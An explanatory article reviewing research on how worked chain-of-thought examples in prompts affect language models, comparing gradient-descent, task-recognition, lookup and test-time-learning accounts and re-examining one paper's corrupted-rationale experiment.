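# Chain-of-thought examples as test-time learning: what makes a worked example useful to the model that reads it

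## Worked examples in a prompt and the claim made about them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on a huge body of writing sets its internal numbers, called weights. After that, a user steers the model through the prompt, which is the text it has to continue. One way to do this is to put solved problems in the prompt before the unsolved one. The model then tends to handle the new problem the way the solved ones were handled, even though its weights haven't changed. This is called in-context learning. There is an old dispute about whether the model really learns anything from the solved problems, as the name implies, and prompts with hundreds of examples have reopened it.

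A short prompt of this kind might run as follows.

> Problem: A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls remain?
> Solution: Four trays of 6 rolls make 24 rolls. 24 − 9 = 15. The answer is 15.
>
> Problem: A train has 3 carriages with 20 seats each. Passengers take 48 seats. How many seats are free?
> Solution: Three carriages of 20 seats make 60 seats. 60 − 48 = 12. The answer is 12.
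>
> Problem: Nina buys 5 packs of 8 pencils and gives away 13 pencils. How many does she keep?
> Solution:

The text ends there, and the model continues it. If it does so correctly, it writes that five packs of 8 make 40 pencils, that 40 − 13 = 27, and that the answer is 27.

Each solved problem here is a *worked example*, which many papers call a demonstration. The written steps between its question and its answer are its *rationale*. A *chain of thought* is any series of steps written before a final answer, whether in an example or in the model's own output. The *target model* is the one that reads the examples and must answer the new question. It needs a separate name because a person or a different model may have written the rationales. Without the two solved problems, the prompt would be *zero-shot*. A prompt with a handful of examples is *few-shot*, and one with dozens to hundreds is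 *many-shot*. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out the first two labels. It used few-shot to mean as many examples as would fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100, so some prompts it called few-shot would now be called many-shot.

### From eight examples to hundreds

GPT-3's examples were mostly question-answer pairs without reasoning steps, and such prompts did badly on problems that take several steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the steps, making each example a triple of input, chain of thought and output. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used the same eight on four of their five sets of arithmetic problems. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest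 GPT and PaLM models, while small models gained nothing. Other groups had already trained models on written rationales, and the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, which are intermediate computations meant mainly for work with programs. A few months after Wei's paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima and Gu, 2022) showed that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer got models to reason in steps without any examples.

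Eight examples were also about as many as people had room for. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and GPT-3's held 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Windows then grew much larger, and *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) cites a technique that extends them to two million tokens. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) fit more than 2,000 short examples into one prompt, about as many as some people would use to retrain a model.

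Wei's examples and Kojima's sentence both get a model to write out steps it would otherwise skip. Newer *reasoning models* don't need such prompting, because training has made them think at length before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built one. The first version, R1-Zero, worked through problems using a template that instructed it to think before answering. Training rewarded correct final answers and adherence to the template, and provided no human-written solutions to imitate. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

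A model that already reasons in steps doesn't need a rationale in the prompt to make it do so. If worked examples still help such a model, they must help in another way, perhaps by showing it a method it would not have chosen. They might also hinder it. Guo and colleagues left human solutions out of R1-Zero's training because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model found for itself.

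### The argument

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (chain-of-thought in-context learning), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts with up to 128 worked examples that include rationales. Other researchers had studied classification, where the model only has to label a text, for instance by assigning "lost or stolen card" to a message to a bank. They found that more examples reliably help, that the order of the examples matters less as the prompt grows, and that choosing examples similar to the new text also helps. Chung, Liu and colleagues report that these patterns do not hold on tasks that need reasoning.

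Chung and colleagues first observe that adding worked examples improves reasoning models but makes ordinary instruction-tuned models unstable and often worse. They also find that picking the examples whose questions most resemble the new one works for bank messages but fails for mathematics and detective stories. They attribute this to *procedural compatibility*, meaning whether the method in an example also solves the new question, since two problems can look alike but need different methods. Finally, shuffling the same worked examples changes accuracy, and the change is larger when there are more of them.

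On reasoning tasks, they find that examples closely matching the question don't help, and that the arrangement of the examples matters. Neither result would be expected if the model were using the prompt as a store of patterns to match against. They therefore propose that the examples work as training data, and that reading them adapts the model without changing its weights, shaping a procedure for solving the task. This is *test-time learning*, where test time is when the model is used rather than trained. They add an experiment meant to show this more directly, in which every question and answer stays in place but one rationale replaces all the others.

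If this reading is right, the examples in a prompt should be easy for the target model to understand, and each should lead gradually to the next. Experiments with rationales that the target model wrote itself support the first principle. The second rests on a measure of how sharply a sequence of examples turns, called its curvature, and a method for putting examples in a smoother order. Both principles borrow openly from teaching, and the plain-language summary of *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* recommends treating reasoning examples "less like a database to search and more like a curriculum". One principle draws on the "zone of proximal development", the range between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help, and the other draws on the well-ordered textbook.

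An earlier abstract of the study, titled *On the Role of Chain of Thoughts in the Long In-Context Learning*, already reports the failure of similarity and the advantage of self-written rationales. It attributes them to "alignment with the LLM's internal reasoning processes" and does not mention test-time learning. A reader could therefore accept every number in the later paper and still prefer the earlier explanation, or one of the rival explanations below.

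### Rival readings

Perhaps the model looks up a similar example and copies it. In the prompt above, it would find the problem about rolls, keep the pattern of multiplying and then subtracting, and change the numbers. More examples would help because the prompt would be more likely to contain a close match. Bertsch and colleagues have good evidence for this, mostly from classification. They restricted attention, the mechanism by which one part of a text draws on another, so that each example could draw only on nearby examples while the test question could still draw on all of them. Accuracy barely fell, provided each example could draw on a few dozen neighbours. Long prompts therefore seemed to help mainly by giving the test question more examples to draw on, with little building up from one example to the next. Chung and colleagues accept this account for classification, but their second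 observation is an argument against extending it to reasoning.

Alternatively, the examples may only evoke abilities the model already has. Any current model can work out 5 × 8 − 13, and on this account the examples about rolls and train seats only signal that the task calls for arithmetic. The best-known evidence comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. Across 12 models, they replaced the correct labels in classification and multiple-choice examples with random ones, and performance generally dropped by five points or less. A model that learned the task from the pairing of inputs and labels should have done far worse. Kojima and Gu's sentence also supports this account, since it contains no method that a model could learn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes few-shot examples as priming the model to select the right background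 knowledge.

Examples can have a large effect by evoking abilities a model already has, and these can involve more than old knowledge. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) includes tests of three recent closed models on puzzles about small graphs. The possible answers are fruit names, and the models are told to give no explanation. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra passes 80% accuracy once it has 32 examples. As the title suggests, the examples here bring out the use of information in the prompt itself.

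Worked examples may mainly teach the answer format. Both solved problems above end with "The answer is" and a number. A model that copies only this ending will still score better if the scoring script looks for a number there. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found a fault in widely used software for scoring GSM8K. The software took the last number in the output as the answer, but models given no examples often put their answers inside a box command, so it marked correct answers wrong. With the script repaired, recent strong models generally did as well or better without examples. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, when a language model writes and revises prompts automatically, some of the gain comes from closer adherence to format instructions rather than better reasoning.

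Each of these accounts could be right about different tasks, or about different parts of one gain, but they predict different things. If examples help only by showing the format, the benefit should vanish once the scoring script can parse any reasonable answer. If they only evoke abilities the model already has, scrambling a rationale should do little harm, and a good instruction should be able to replace the examples. Copying and learning are harder to tell apart because both require the content of the rationales to matter. Chung and colleagues try to distinguish them mainly through similarity and order.

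### Models, tasks and scoring

Chung and colleagues test eight open-weight models. Four are ordinary instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), and Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion). The other four are reasoning models: Qwen3 (8 and 14 billion), QwQ (32 billion), and DeepSeek-R1 (685 billion). They add OpenAI's closed gpt-5.2 when testing the ordering method.

Chung and colleagues use five classification tasks: two from the SuperGLUE collection and three with many labels, which are TREC (50 types of question), NLU (68 intentions in conversation) and BANKING77 (77 intentions of bank customers). The reasoning tasks are GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH, and DetectiveQA, which asks about the plots of detective novels and gives the model the evidence. MATH has 12,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level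 5*. It is divided by subject, and most of the tables cover geometry and number theory. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, supplied a full step-by-step solution with every problem. Chung and colleagues use these solutions, which they call *dataset rationales*, in their examples unless they say otherwise. DetectiveQA also has annotated reasoning. They removed every DetectiveQA test question whose novel also appears in the training set, since a worked example could otherwise give away the plot.

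Worked examples can take up much of a prompt. A geometry example can be about 30 times as long as one from BANKING77, which averages 27 tokens according to Bertsch and colleagues. At that length, 128 geometry examples come to roughly 105,000 tokens, not far below the 131,000 that Chung and colleagues allow the Qwen models. The main tables cover 16 to 128 examples and compare larger prompts with smaller ones, or one order with another. They have no row for zero examples, so they don't show whether the examples improve on a prompt with none.

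The model writes freely, and a script extracts the final answer and counts it as correct only if it exactly matches the reference. One passage misleadingly describes the geometry task as "proof generation", but the script doesn't check the proof. A faulty derivation that reaches the right number earns full credit, though this may be rare. When Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers from one model, only two were correct by coincidence. For both mathematics sets, the prompt specifies the answer format and ends with Kojima's phrase "Let's think step by step", however many examples it includes. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that any later difference in scores comes from the examples teaching the answer format.

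Chung and colleagues do not state how many questions each test contains, but we can work it out from the percentages. Geometry scores differ by multiples of about 0.21 percentage points, which is one question in 479. A score of 73.07%, for instance, is 350 correct out of 479. The same arithmetic works for the other two tasks.

| Test set | Implied number of questions | Value of one question |
|---|---|---|
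| MATH geometry | 479 | 0.21 points |
| MATH number theory | 540 | 0.19 points |
| DetectiveQA | 154 | 0.65 points |

A few scores, including 75.11% in geometry and 88.56% in number theory, don't match any whole number of correct answers and may be misprints or averages. So many of the other scores fit that the test-set sizes are still hard to doubt. On DetectiveQA, a gap of two points is three questions. If the questions are a random sample, a score near 73% has a standard error of about 3.6 points on DetectiveQA and 2 points in geometry. Two prompts tested on the same questions can be compared more precisely than that, but how much more depends on which questions the model answered correctly with each prompt.

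## In what sense a model learns from its prompt

In ordinary machine learning, learning means changing a model's weights to reduce its errors on a set of examples. A model's weights don't change when it reads a prompt. It computes activations, which are temporary numbers for each token, and these must hold whatever it gets from the examples. So when Chung and colleagues describe learning at test time, "learning" could mean several different things.

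The activations might carry out something like a training step, or they might only identify a task the model already knows, or they might store the examples so that later tokens can look them up. Researchers have worked out each idea in some detail, though nearly always for short examples without rationales.

### A training step inside the network

Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent. They measure the error on some examples, work out which small change to the weights would reduce it fastest, make that change, and repeat. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that one layer of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, can do the equivalent of one such step on the examples in its input without changing its own weights.

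The derivation is short. Let each example be an input $x_i$, which is a list of numbers, with a target number $y_i$. We want a list of weights $w$ whose dot product with each input (multiply matching entries, then add) comes close to the target. The squared error is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

and its gradient is $\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. A step of size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient from $w$. If $w$ starts at zero, every prediction is zero and the step gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then

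$$w \cdot x = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

(Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples where this version sums it, which only rescales the step.)

Suppose the examples are (1, 0) with target 2 and (0, 1) with target 3, and the step size is 1. The new weights are 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3). The query (1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with each example input, so the prediction is 2 + 3 = 5.

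Attention can produce the same number without any weights $w$. In an attention layer, each position in the text has a key and a value, and the position being updated has a query. The layer multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query, then adds up the results. If the keys are the $x_i$, the values are the $y_i$ and the query is $x$, the total is $\sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x)$, which is the prediction above. Before multiplying, standard attention puts the dot products through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them add up to one. Here that would give each value a weight of one half and return 2.5. Von Oswald and colleagues dropped the softmax, and the simplified version is called linear attention.

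To test whether training would produce such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on made-up regression problems, each with ten examples and a new hidden rule. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the ones they had constructed by hand. On inputs larger than any in the training data, the layer's errors also grew just as those of gradient descent did. This is good evidence that these small models implement gradient descent, because a layer that only produced similar answers would probably have made different errors. Deeper stacks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and they matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step.

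The sum is the same in any order, since 2 + 3 = 3 + 2. This is therefore a case of learning from a prompt in which order has no effect, although Chung and colleagues treat sensitivity to order as a sign of learning. Order does matter if the learner takes the examples one at a time and corrects itself after each. If it sees (1, 0) with target 2 and then (1, 1) with target 3, again with step size 1, its weights go from (0, 0) to (2, 0) to (3, 1). In the reverse order, they go from (0, 0) to (3, 3) to (2, 3). For the query (0, 1), the first learner predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.

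### Do real language models do this?

Von Oswald and colleagues restrict their findings to small transformers and simple regression. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi doubt that anything similar happens in a language model. Their first objection is that the small transformers trained only on sequences of regression examples, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text and becomes able to use examples as a by-product. Training a network to do regression in context therefore shows what the architecture can express, but not what a language model has learned to do.

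They also object that the hand-built weights are very unlike real ones. More than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that make keys and queries would have to be zero, but far fewer are close to zero in LLaMA, the open Meta model they examined. This objection is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match their construction, and much denser matrices can have the same product. A better objection is that the step size in the construction depends on the number of examples, and nobody has explained how a model would obtain that number.

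Shen and colleagues then compared the two processes directly in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They gave the model between one and eight labelled texts, either in the prompt or as data for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. The model's ten likeliest next tokens agreed less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Prompting was usually more accurate. On AG News, where the task is to name the topic of a news story, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 examples to reach 69%. Shuffling eight examples in the prompt also changed the model's output far more than shuffling them during fine-tuning, even with training methods that take the examples in sequence.

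This evidence counts heavily against the strong claim that reading examples amounts to fine-tuning the whole model on them. It counts less strongly against the claim that reading them amounts to a gradient step on some smaller model inside the large one, because nobody knows where to look for that smaller model. Shen and colleagues made educated guesses, testing the value matrices of single layers, and say they could not search exhaustively. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

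A model that correctly separates business news from sports news after reading eight examples could probably already distinguish the two, because eight examples are very few from which to learn the difference.

### Recognising a task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned that thought into a theory. Documents tend to stick to one theme or format, so a model that predicts text well has to infer from the opening what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden theme a latent concept. A biography, for instance, often goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. If a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", the model infers that the shared concept is nationality and continues with "Polish". In symbols,

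$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The model's prediction is an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt. Examples change these weights. Suppose there are only two concepts, equally likely at the start, and each example is four times as probable under the right one. After one example, the right concept has a probability of 80%. After three, the odds are 64 to 1, or about 98%. The model learns only which task the user has in mind, and nothing new about nationality.

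Xie and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, the prediction becomes as good as possible with enough examples. Pretraining must have covered the right concept, and each example must reveal more about that concept than the prompt's odd format obscures. The format is odd because ordinary text rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Even when several concepts are too similar to tell apart, longer examples reduce the error, because the inputs also carry information. This result is relevant to rationales, which make examples much longer.

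Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small models trained on artificial text. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. But the models were also sensitive to the order of the examples, and in some settings they did better with no examples than with a few. The researchers note that both effects also occur in real language models.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) make a similar but broader argument in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. They argue that any model trained to predict sequences from a mixture of sources must adapt to its context, because the context shows which source the sequence comes from. How well the model does on a task in a prompt depends mathematically on the collection of tasks it met in pretraining. But the theory in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) allows for two errors, selecting the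 wrong task and generalising badly from the examples, so a model could still have something to learn after it has recognised the task.

The most practical test of the recognition account comes from *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023). If examples work by pointing to a task, the best ones are those that point to it most clearly. For independent examples $e_1, \dots, e_k$ and a task $\theta$, they write

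$$P(\theta \mid e_1, \dots, e_k) = \frac{\prod_i P(\theta \mid e_i)}{P(\theta)^{k-1}}$$

so each example can be scored by itself. Since this is a product, order drops out here too. Wang and colleagues trained a few artificial words to stand for each task in a small GPT-2 model, and picked the four examples after which the model found those words most probable. The same four then went to larger models. Over eight classification sets, accuracy was 12.5% higher in relative terms than with randomly chosen examples, and shuffling the chosen examples mostly made no difference.

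On 200 GSM8K test questions, ChatGPT scored 76.5% with random examples and 81.2% with examples picked by a version of Llama 2. All the examples included written solutions. The high-scoring solutions contained more words like "so" and "thus". This fits the idea that a rationale helps by signalling that the task calls for deduction, but such solutions may also just be easier to learn from.

### What random labels showed, and what later work corrected

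For some time the best evidence for recognition was an experiment by Min and colleagues that gave the examples in a prompt random labels. With 16 examples per prompt, this lowered performance by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it more, generally by 3 to 16 points, as did using random English words as labels, which lowered it by 5 to 16 points for models that predict the label directly. So the examples seemed to convey what the inputs look like and which answers are possible, but hardly anything about which answer goes with which input. Performance also improved little beyond eight examples, as one would expect if the model only has to recognise the task.

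The averages hid large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports separate results for 17 classification sets. On a hate-speech set, the model GPT-J scored as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Across all the sets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for every percentage point of labels made wrong. The tasks where labels seemed not to matter were mostly ones the model could barely do, and a model that is guessing can't get much worse. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) finds that when the examples resemble the test question, random labels significantly reduce performance on almost every set.

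Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, asked what a proper learner would do with the examples. It would use their labels, follow those labels even against its earlier leanings if given enough data, and give every example equal weight.

Language models pass the first of these tests. The largest model that Kossen and colleagues studied, with 70 billion parameters, assigned lower probability to the correct answers on all nine tasks when the examples had random labels. Kossen and colleagues think Min and colleagues missed this partly because they measured accuracy, which moves less than probability, and partly because they stopped at 16 examples and used mostly small models. To rule out recognition altogether, Kossen and colleagues built a task from private messages between two of the paper's authors. The model had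 to say who wrote each message, and the pretraining data could not have contained the answers. The models did clearly better than chance and improved as the number of examples grew, so in at least this case they learned something new from the prompt.

Models failed the other two tests. When the labels contradicted what a model already believed, its performance levelled off and it did not come to follow the new labels. When the labelling rule changed partway through the prompt, the examples nearest the question had more influence on the answer. On this evidence, in-context learning is a form of learning, but it doesn't treat all information equally, as textbook learning does.

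### Looking up a label

The studies above infer what a model does from its answers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces the computation inside three base models (models not trained to follow instructions) with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt pairs short sentences with invented labels, for example "bar" for a complaint about a restaurant and "foo" for a description of a pleasant evening. The model then has to label one more sentence.

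An attention layer runs many attention operations in parallel, and each is called a head. Gao and Gao found that about twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, such as pleasant or unpleasant, to the label token that follows it. The label token then holds the sentence's class as a key and the label itself as the value. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored keys and copy out the labels that match. Roughly two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, make whichever label came last less likely.

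They tested each part by building pairs of prompts that differ in one place and moving activations from one to the other. They measured the effects in nats, a logarithmic unit where a gain of one nat multiplies the odds of the right label by about 2.7. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reverses the answer, and in Qwen3-4B the values at the label tokens in the upper layers account for 86% of that effect. Replacing one sentence with one from the other class, while keeping the label, lowers the log-odds of the right label by 2.87 nats, and the keys account for 2.35 of those. Replacing it with a sentence from the same class changes the answer by only 0.08 nats, so little about the sentence besides its class affects the answer.

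Switching off groups of heads confirms their roles. Switching off twenty of the heads that look up labels lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 0.74 nats, which is about all of it, while switching off twenty random heads from the same layers changes almost nothing. Switching off the heads that act as brakes nearly triples the preference in nats, raising the odds from about 2 to 1 to about 8 to 1, but the model then favours whichever label came last. Even with those heads on, shuffling the examples shifts the result by more than a nat on half of the prompts, although the average stays the same.

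The number of examples matters in a way neither of the other accounts would suggest. With one example per label, the model gives the right label only about 20% of the time, often because it gives no label at all. With two per label it is right 60 to 80% of the time, and with six, 96%. A signal that some label has occurred twice makes the model much more likely to look anything up. Past that point, extra examples have to share the model's attention. One head gave 18% of its attention to the matching slots when there were six, and 19% when a longer prompt of eighteen examples had nine.

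Gao and Gao report that no step in this process resembles a gradient update. For a single layer, though, the sum $\sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x)$ can be read either as a gradient step or as a lookup with inputs as keys and targets as values, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The difference appears when the sum gives a wrong answer. Suppose the earlier example, (1, 0) with target 2, appears twice alongside (0, 1) with target 3. The sum for the query (1, 1) is now 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, but the correct answer is 5, since the weights (2, 3) still fit every example. A learner that takes repeated gradient steps of size one half predicts 3.5, then 4.25, then 4.625, and approaches 5 because it compares its predictions with the targets at each step. A lookup makes no such comparison, so this circuit doesn't learn if learning requires correcting errors.

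Still, the pairing of "bar" with bad meals is new to the model, which learns it from the prompt. But it can't learn a new class this way. The models never learned some rules, such as those about the third letter of a word, however many examples the prompt contained, and they have no ready representation of such classes where they would need it. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the slots by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%.

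The circuit also provides a way to measure the resistance that Kossen and colleagues observed. When the swapped labels are real words, such as "animal" for sentences about food, the examples and the words' meanings favor opposite answers. In the models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the two influences are about equal. In the Qwen3 family, the influence of meaning falls from 1.03 times that of the examples at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.73 times at 8 billion. Larger models may therefore come closer to following the prompt, whatever its labels.

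Gao and Gao limit their account to sentences with one of two labels, in prompts of at most twelve examples, and they exclude long-form tasks. A prompt with 128 geometry solutions is well outside those limits, and a geometry solution has no single label token where the model could store its class.

### What each account predicts

Nobody developed these accounts for worked examples with long rationales, so applying them here takes some extrapolation. The table gives what seems the most natural reading of each, and Chung and colleagues' proposal is in the last row.

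| Account | Rationales | Number of examples | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | Each written step is one more target to fit, so wrong steps should teach wrong habits | Steady gains as the fit improves | No effect if the model uses all examples at once; some effect if it takes them in turn |
| Task recognition | Extra evidence about which task this is; errors do little harm if the task stays clear | Quick gains, then a plateau | No effect in the ideal formula |
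| Lookup | Useful if they help match an example to the question or contain something to copy | Gains while new examples match, with attention spread over more of them | A pull towards the latest examples, which the brakes partly cancel |
| Test-time learning | Useful if the target model can follow them | Gains for models that can use the reasoning | A strong effect, with gradual sequences doing best |

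The plateau in the second row might come after a jump. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model settles on the single most probable concept instead of averaging over all of them. Its behaviour could then change suddenly when one more example makes a different concept the most probable, even if the average over many prompts looks smooth.

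Rationales are the best way to tell the accounts apart, so the experiment that replaces them with an unsuitable rationale is especially important evidence for test-time learning.

Order is a weaker test of learning than Chung and colleagues suggest. They reason that if examples are a learning signal, their order should matter, because it changes the states that the model passes through as it reads. But order has no effect on a learner that uses all its examples at once, and it does affect a lookup that gives recent examples more weight. A language model also reads from left to right, so it can't use a later example when processing an earlier one, and some sensitivity to order would be unsurprising whatever the model is doing. Different scores from shuffled prompts are therefore little evidence of learning. Stronger evidence would be a gradual sequence that repeatedly beat other arrangements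 of the same examples, including arrangements that end with the same few examples, since extra weight on recent text could not by itself explain that.

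## What the reasoning steps in an example contribute

Written steps should make a task easier to learn because they let the learner work out each step separately. Suppose a task has two steps. The first turns the input into an intermediate number by one of 100 possible rules, and the second turns that number into the answer by one of another 100. A learner who sees only inputs and answers has to find the right pair of rules among 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations. If the examples also show the intermediate number, the learner has only 100 + 100 = 200 rules to check. With three such steps, the learner would have 300 rules to check instead of a million combinations.

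Showing the intermediate number mainly reduces the search, because the number of examples a learner needs grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. If each example rules out nine in ten wrong candidates, four examples reduce 10,000 to about one, and two do the same for 100. The intermediate number therefore halves the examples needed but cuts the search by a factor of 50.

Visible steps save more examples when the answers alone reveal little about the rules. Suppose a wrong pair of rules gives the right answer nine times in ten, but the right intermediate number only one time in ten. An example without steps rules out that pair 10% of the time, and an example with steps rules it out at least 90% of the time. *CoT Information* (2025) defines a ratio that measures how much an example with visible steps is worth compared with one that has only an answer. The ratio is never below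 one, and it applies to supervised training of a learner that accepts any hypothesis consistent with every example.

### A theorem about learning one step at a time

Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, prove a similar result for in-context learning in a transformer. Each example is a list $(x, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}, y)$ of an input, intermediate results and an answer. The learner uses gradient descent to fit one predictor for each step, using that step's input and output in all the examples, and then chains the predictors together. Each predictor is a linear model on fixed features of its input. The proof extends the construction of von Oswald and colleagues so that one group of layers does the gradient steps for the first reasoning step, the next group does those for the second, and so on.

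The error of the whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the errors at each step:

$$\text{total error} \le c_k \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{error}_i$$

Let $N_i(\epsilon, \delta)$ be the number of examples that step $i$ needs to keep its error below $\epsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$. The main theorem says that the number needed for the whole task is

$$N(\epsilon, \delta) = \max_i \, N_i\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{c_k}, \frac{\delta}{k}\right)$$

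A task needs as many examples as its hardest step does. Every example shows every step, so a prompt with enough examples for the hardest step has enough for the others. Splitting the hardest step into easier ones can therefore reduce the number of examples needed.

The theorem makes demanding assumptions. The examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the question, and the number of steps must stay fixed because errors can grow exponentially as the chain gets longer. As Yang, Li and Wipf acknowledge, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a real language model has them.

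The word "unlearnable" in the title refers to tasks such as parity. In a ten-bit parity task, the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at a hidden set of positions are ones, and 0 otherwise. The proof shows that, for long enough inputs, the one-step version of this learner fails however many examples it gets. The two-step version succeeds if each example has an intermediate step that copies the bits at the hidden positions and blanks out the rest. But a different learner could solve the ten-bit task without the intermediate steps. Ten bits have only 1,024 possible sets of positions, and each random example eliminates about half of the wrong ones, so a program that checked them all would almost always find the right set within 20 examples.

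Yang, Li and Wipf gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 examples of such functions. When the answer depended on four hidden positions, GPT-4o answered 54% of questions correctly without the steps, close to guessing, and 94% with them. The answers alone contained enough information to identify the pattern, but GPT-4o couldn't find it. When the answer depended on all ten positions, the extra step just copied the input and made no difference to accuracy (51% without it, 50% with it).

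They also tested the claim about the hardest step. Each task started with a pair of integers and applied a chain of operations, each adding, subtracting or multiplying the two numbers. They gave GPT-4o ten examples of each task. When the examples showed the result of every operation, it succeeded on 97% of one-operation chains and 56% of eight-operation chains. When the examples left out the intermediate result, it succeeded on 35% of two-operation chains. Eight easy steps were therefore easier to learn than one step that combined two operations, although errors did accumulate over longer chains.

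In the theorem, every example applies the same rule at the first step, the same rule at the second, and so on. Geometry solutions in a prompt don't share their steps this way. One solution in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* uses the ratio of sides in a triangle with a 60-degree angle, and another computes an area in two ways. At most, the theorem might apply to small steps that recur in many solutions. A current model also already knows the Pythagorean theorem, so it has much less to learn from such examples than GPT-4o had to learn about a hidden set of bits.

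### Giving every example the same rationale

Chung and colleagues present one experiment as direct evidence that models pick up procedures from their examples. They keep every geometry question and final answer but replace each rationale with the one from the first example. Each later example therefore has its own question, then the solution to the first question, then the correct answer to its own question.

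| Model | Rationales | 16 examples | 128 examples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Valid | 57.62 | 67.01 | 9.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | Corrupted | 57.62 | 65.76 | 8.14 |
| Qwen3-14B | Valid | 66.17 | 73.07 | 6.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | Corrupted | 67.01 | 70.56 | 3.55 |

With 16 examples, the corruption does not lower accuracy, and the larger model gets four more questions right. With 128, the corruption lowers accuracy. Chung and colleagues conclude that once a prompt contains enough informative rationales, reasoning models use the steps in them rather than just memorising answers or responding to a long prompt.

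The differences at 128 examples are small, though, at about 6 questions out of 479 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 12 for the 14-billion-parameter one. If switching prompts changed whether the answer was correct on 48 questions, a tenth of the test, then a difference of 12 would be about 1.7 standard errors and a difference of 6 about 0.9. Chung and colleagues don't report how much scores vary over repeated runs of this test, but they do for number theory, where reordering 128 valid examples changes Qwen3-8B's score with a standard deviation of 1.42 points. That is more than the 1.25 points the same model loses in geometry when the examples are corrupted.

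If we take the scores at face value, most of the benefit of the longer prompt doesn't depend on matching rationales. Without them, the 8-billion-parameter model keeps 8.14 of its 9.39 points of gain, or 87%, and the 14-billion one keeps 3.55 of 6.90, or 51%. The 51% is measured from the corrupted prompt with 16 examples; measured from the valid prompt with 16, it would be 64%. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than Chung and colleagues make. Valid procedures may account for up to about half of the larger model's gain from more examples, and for very little of the smaller model's.

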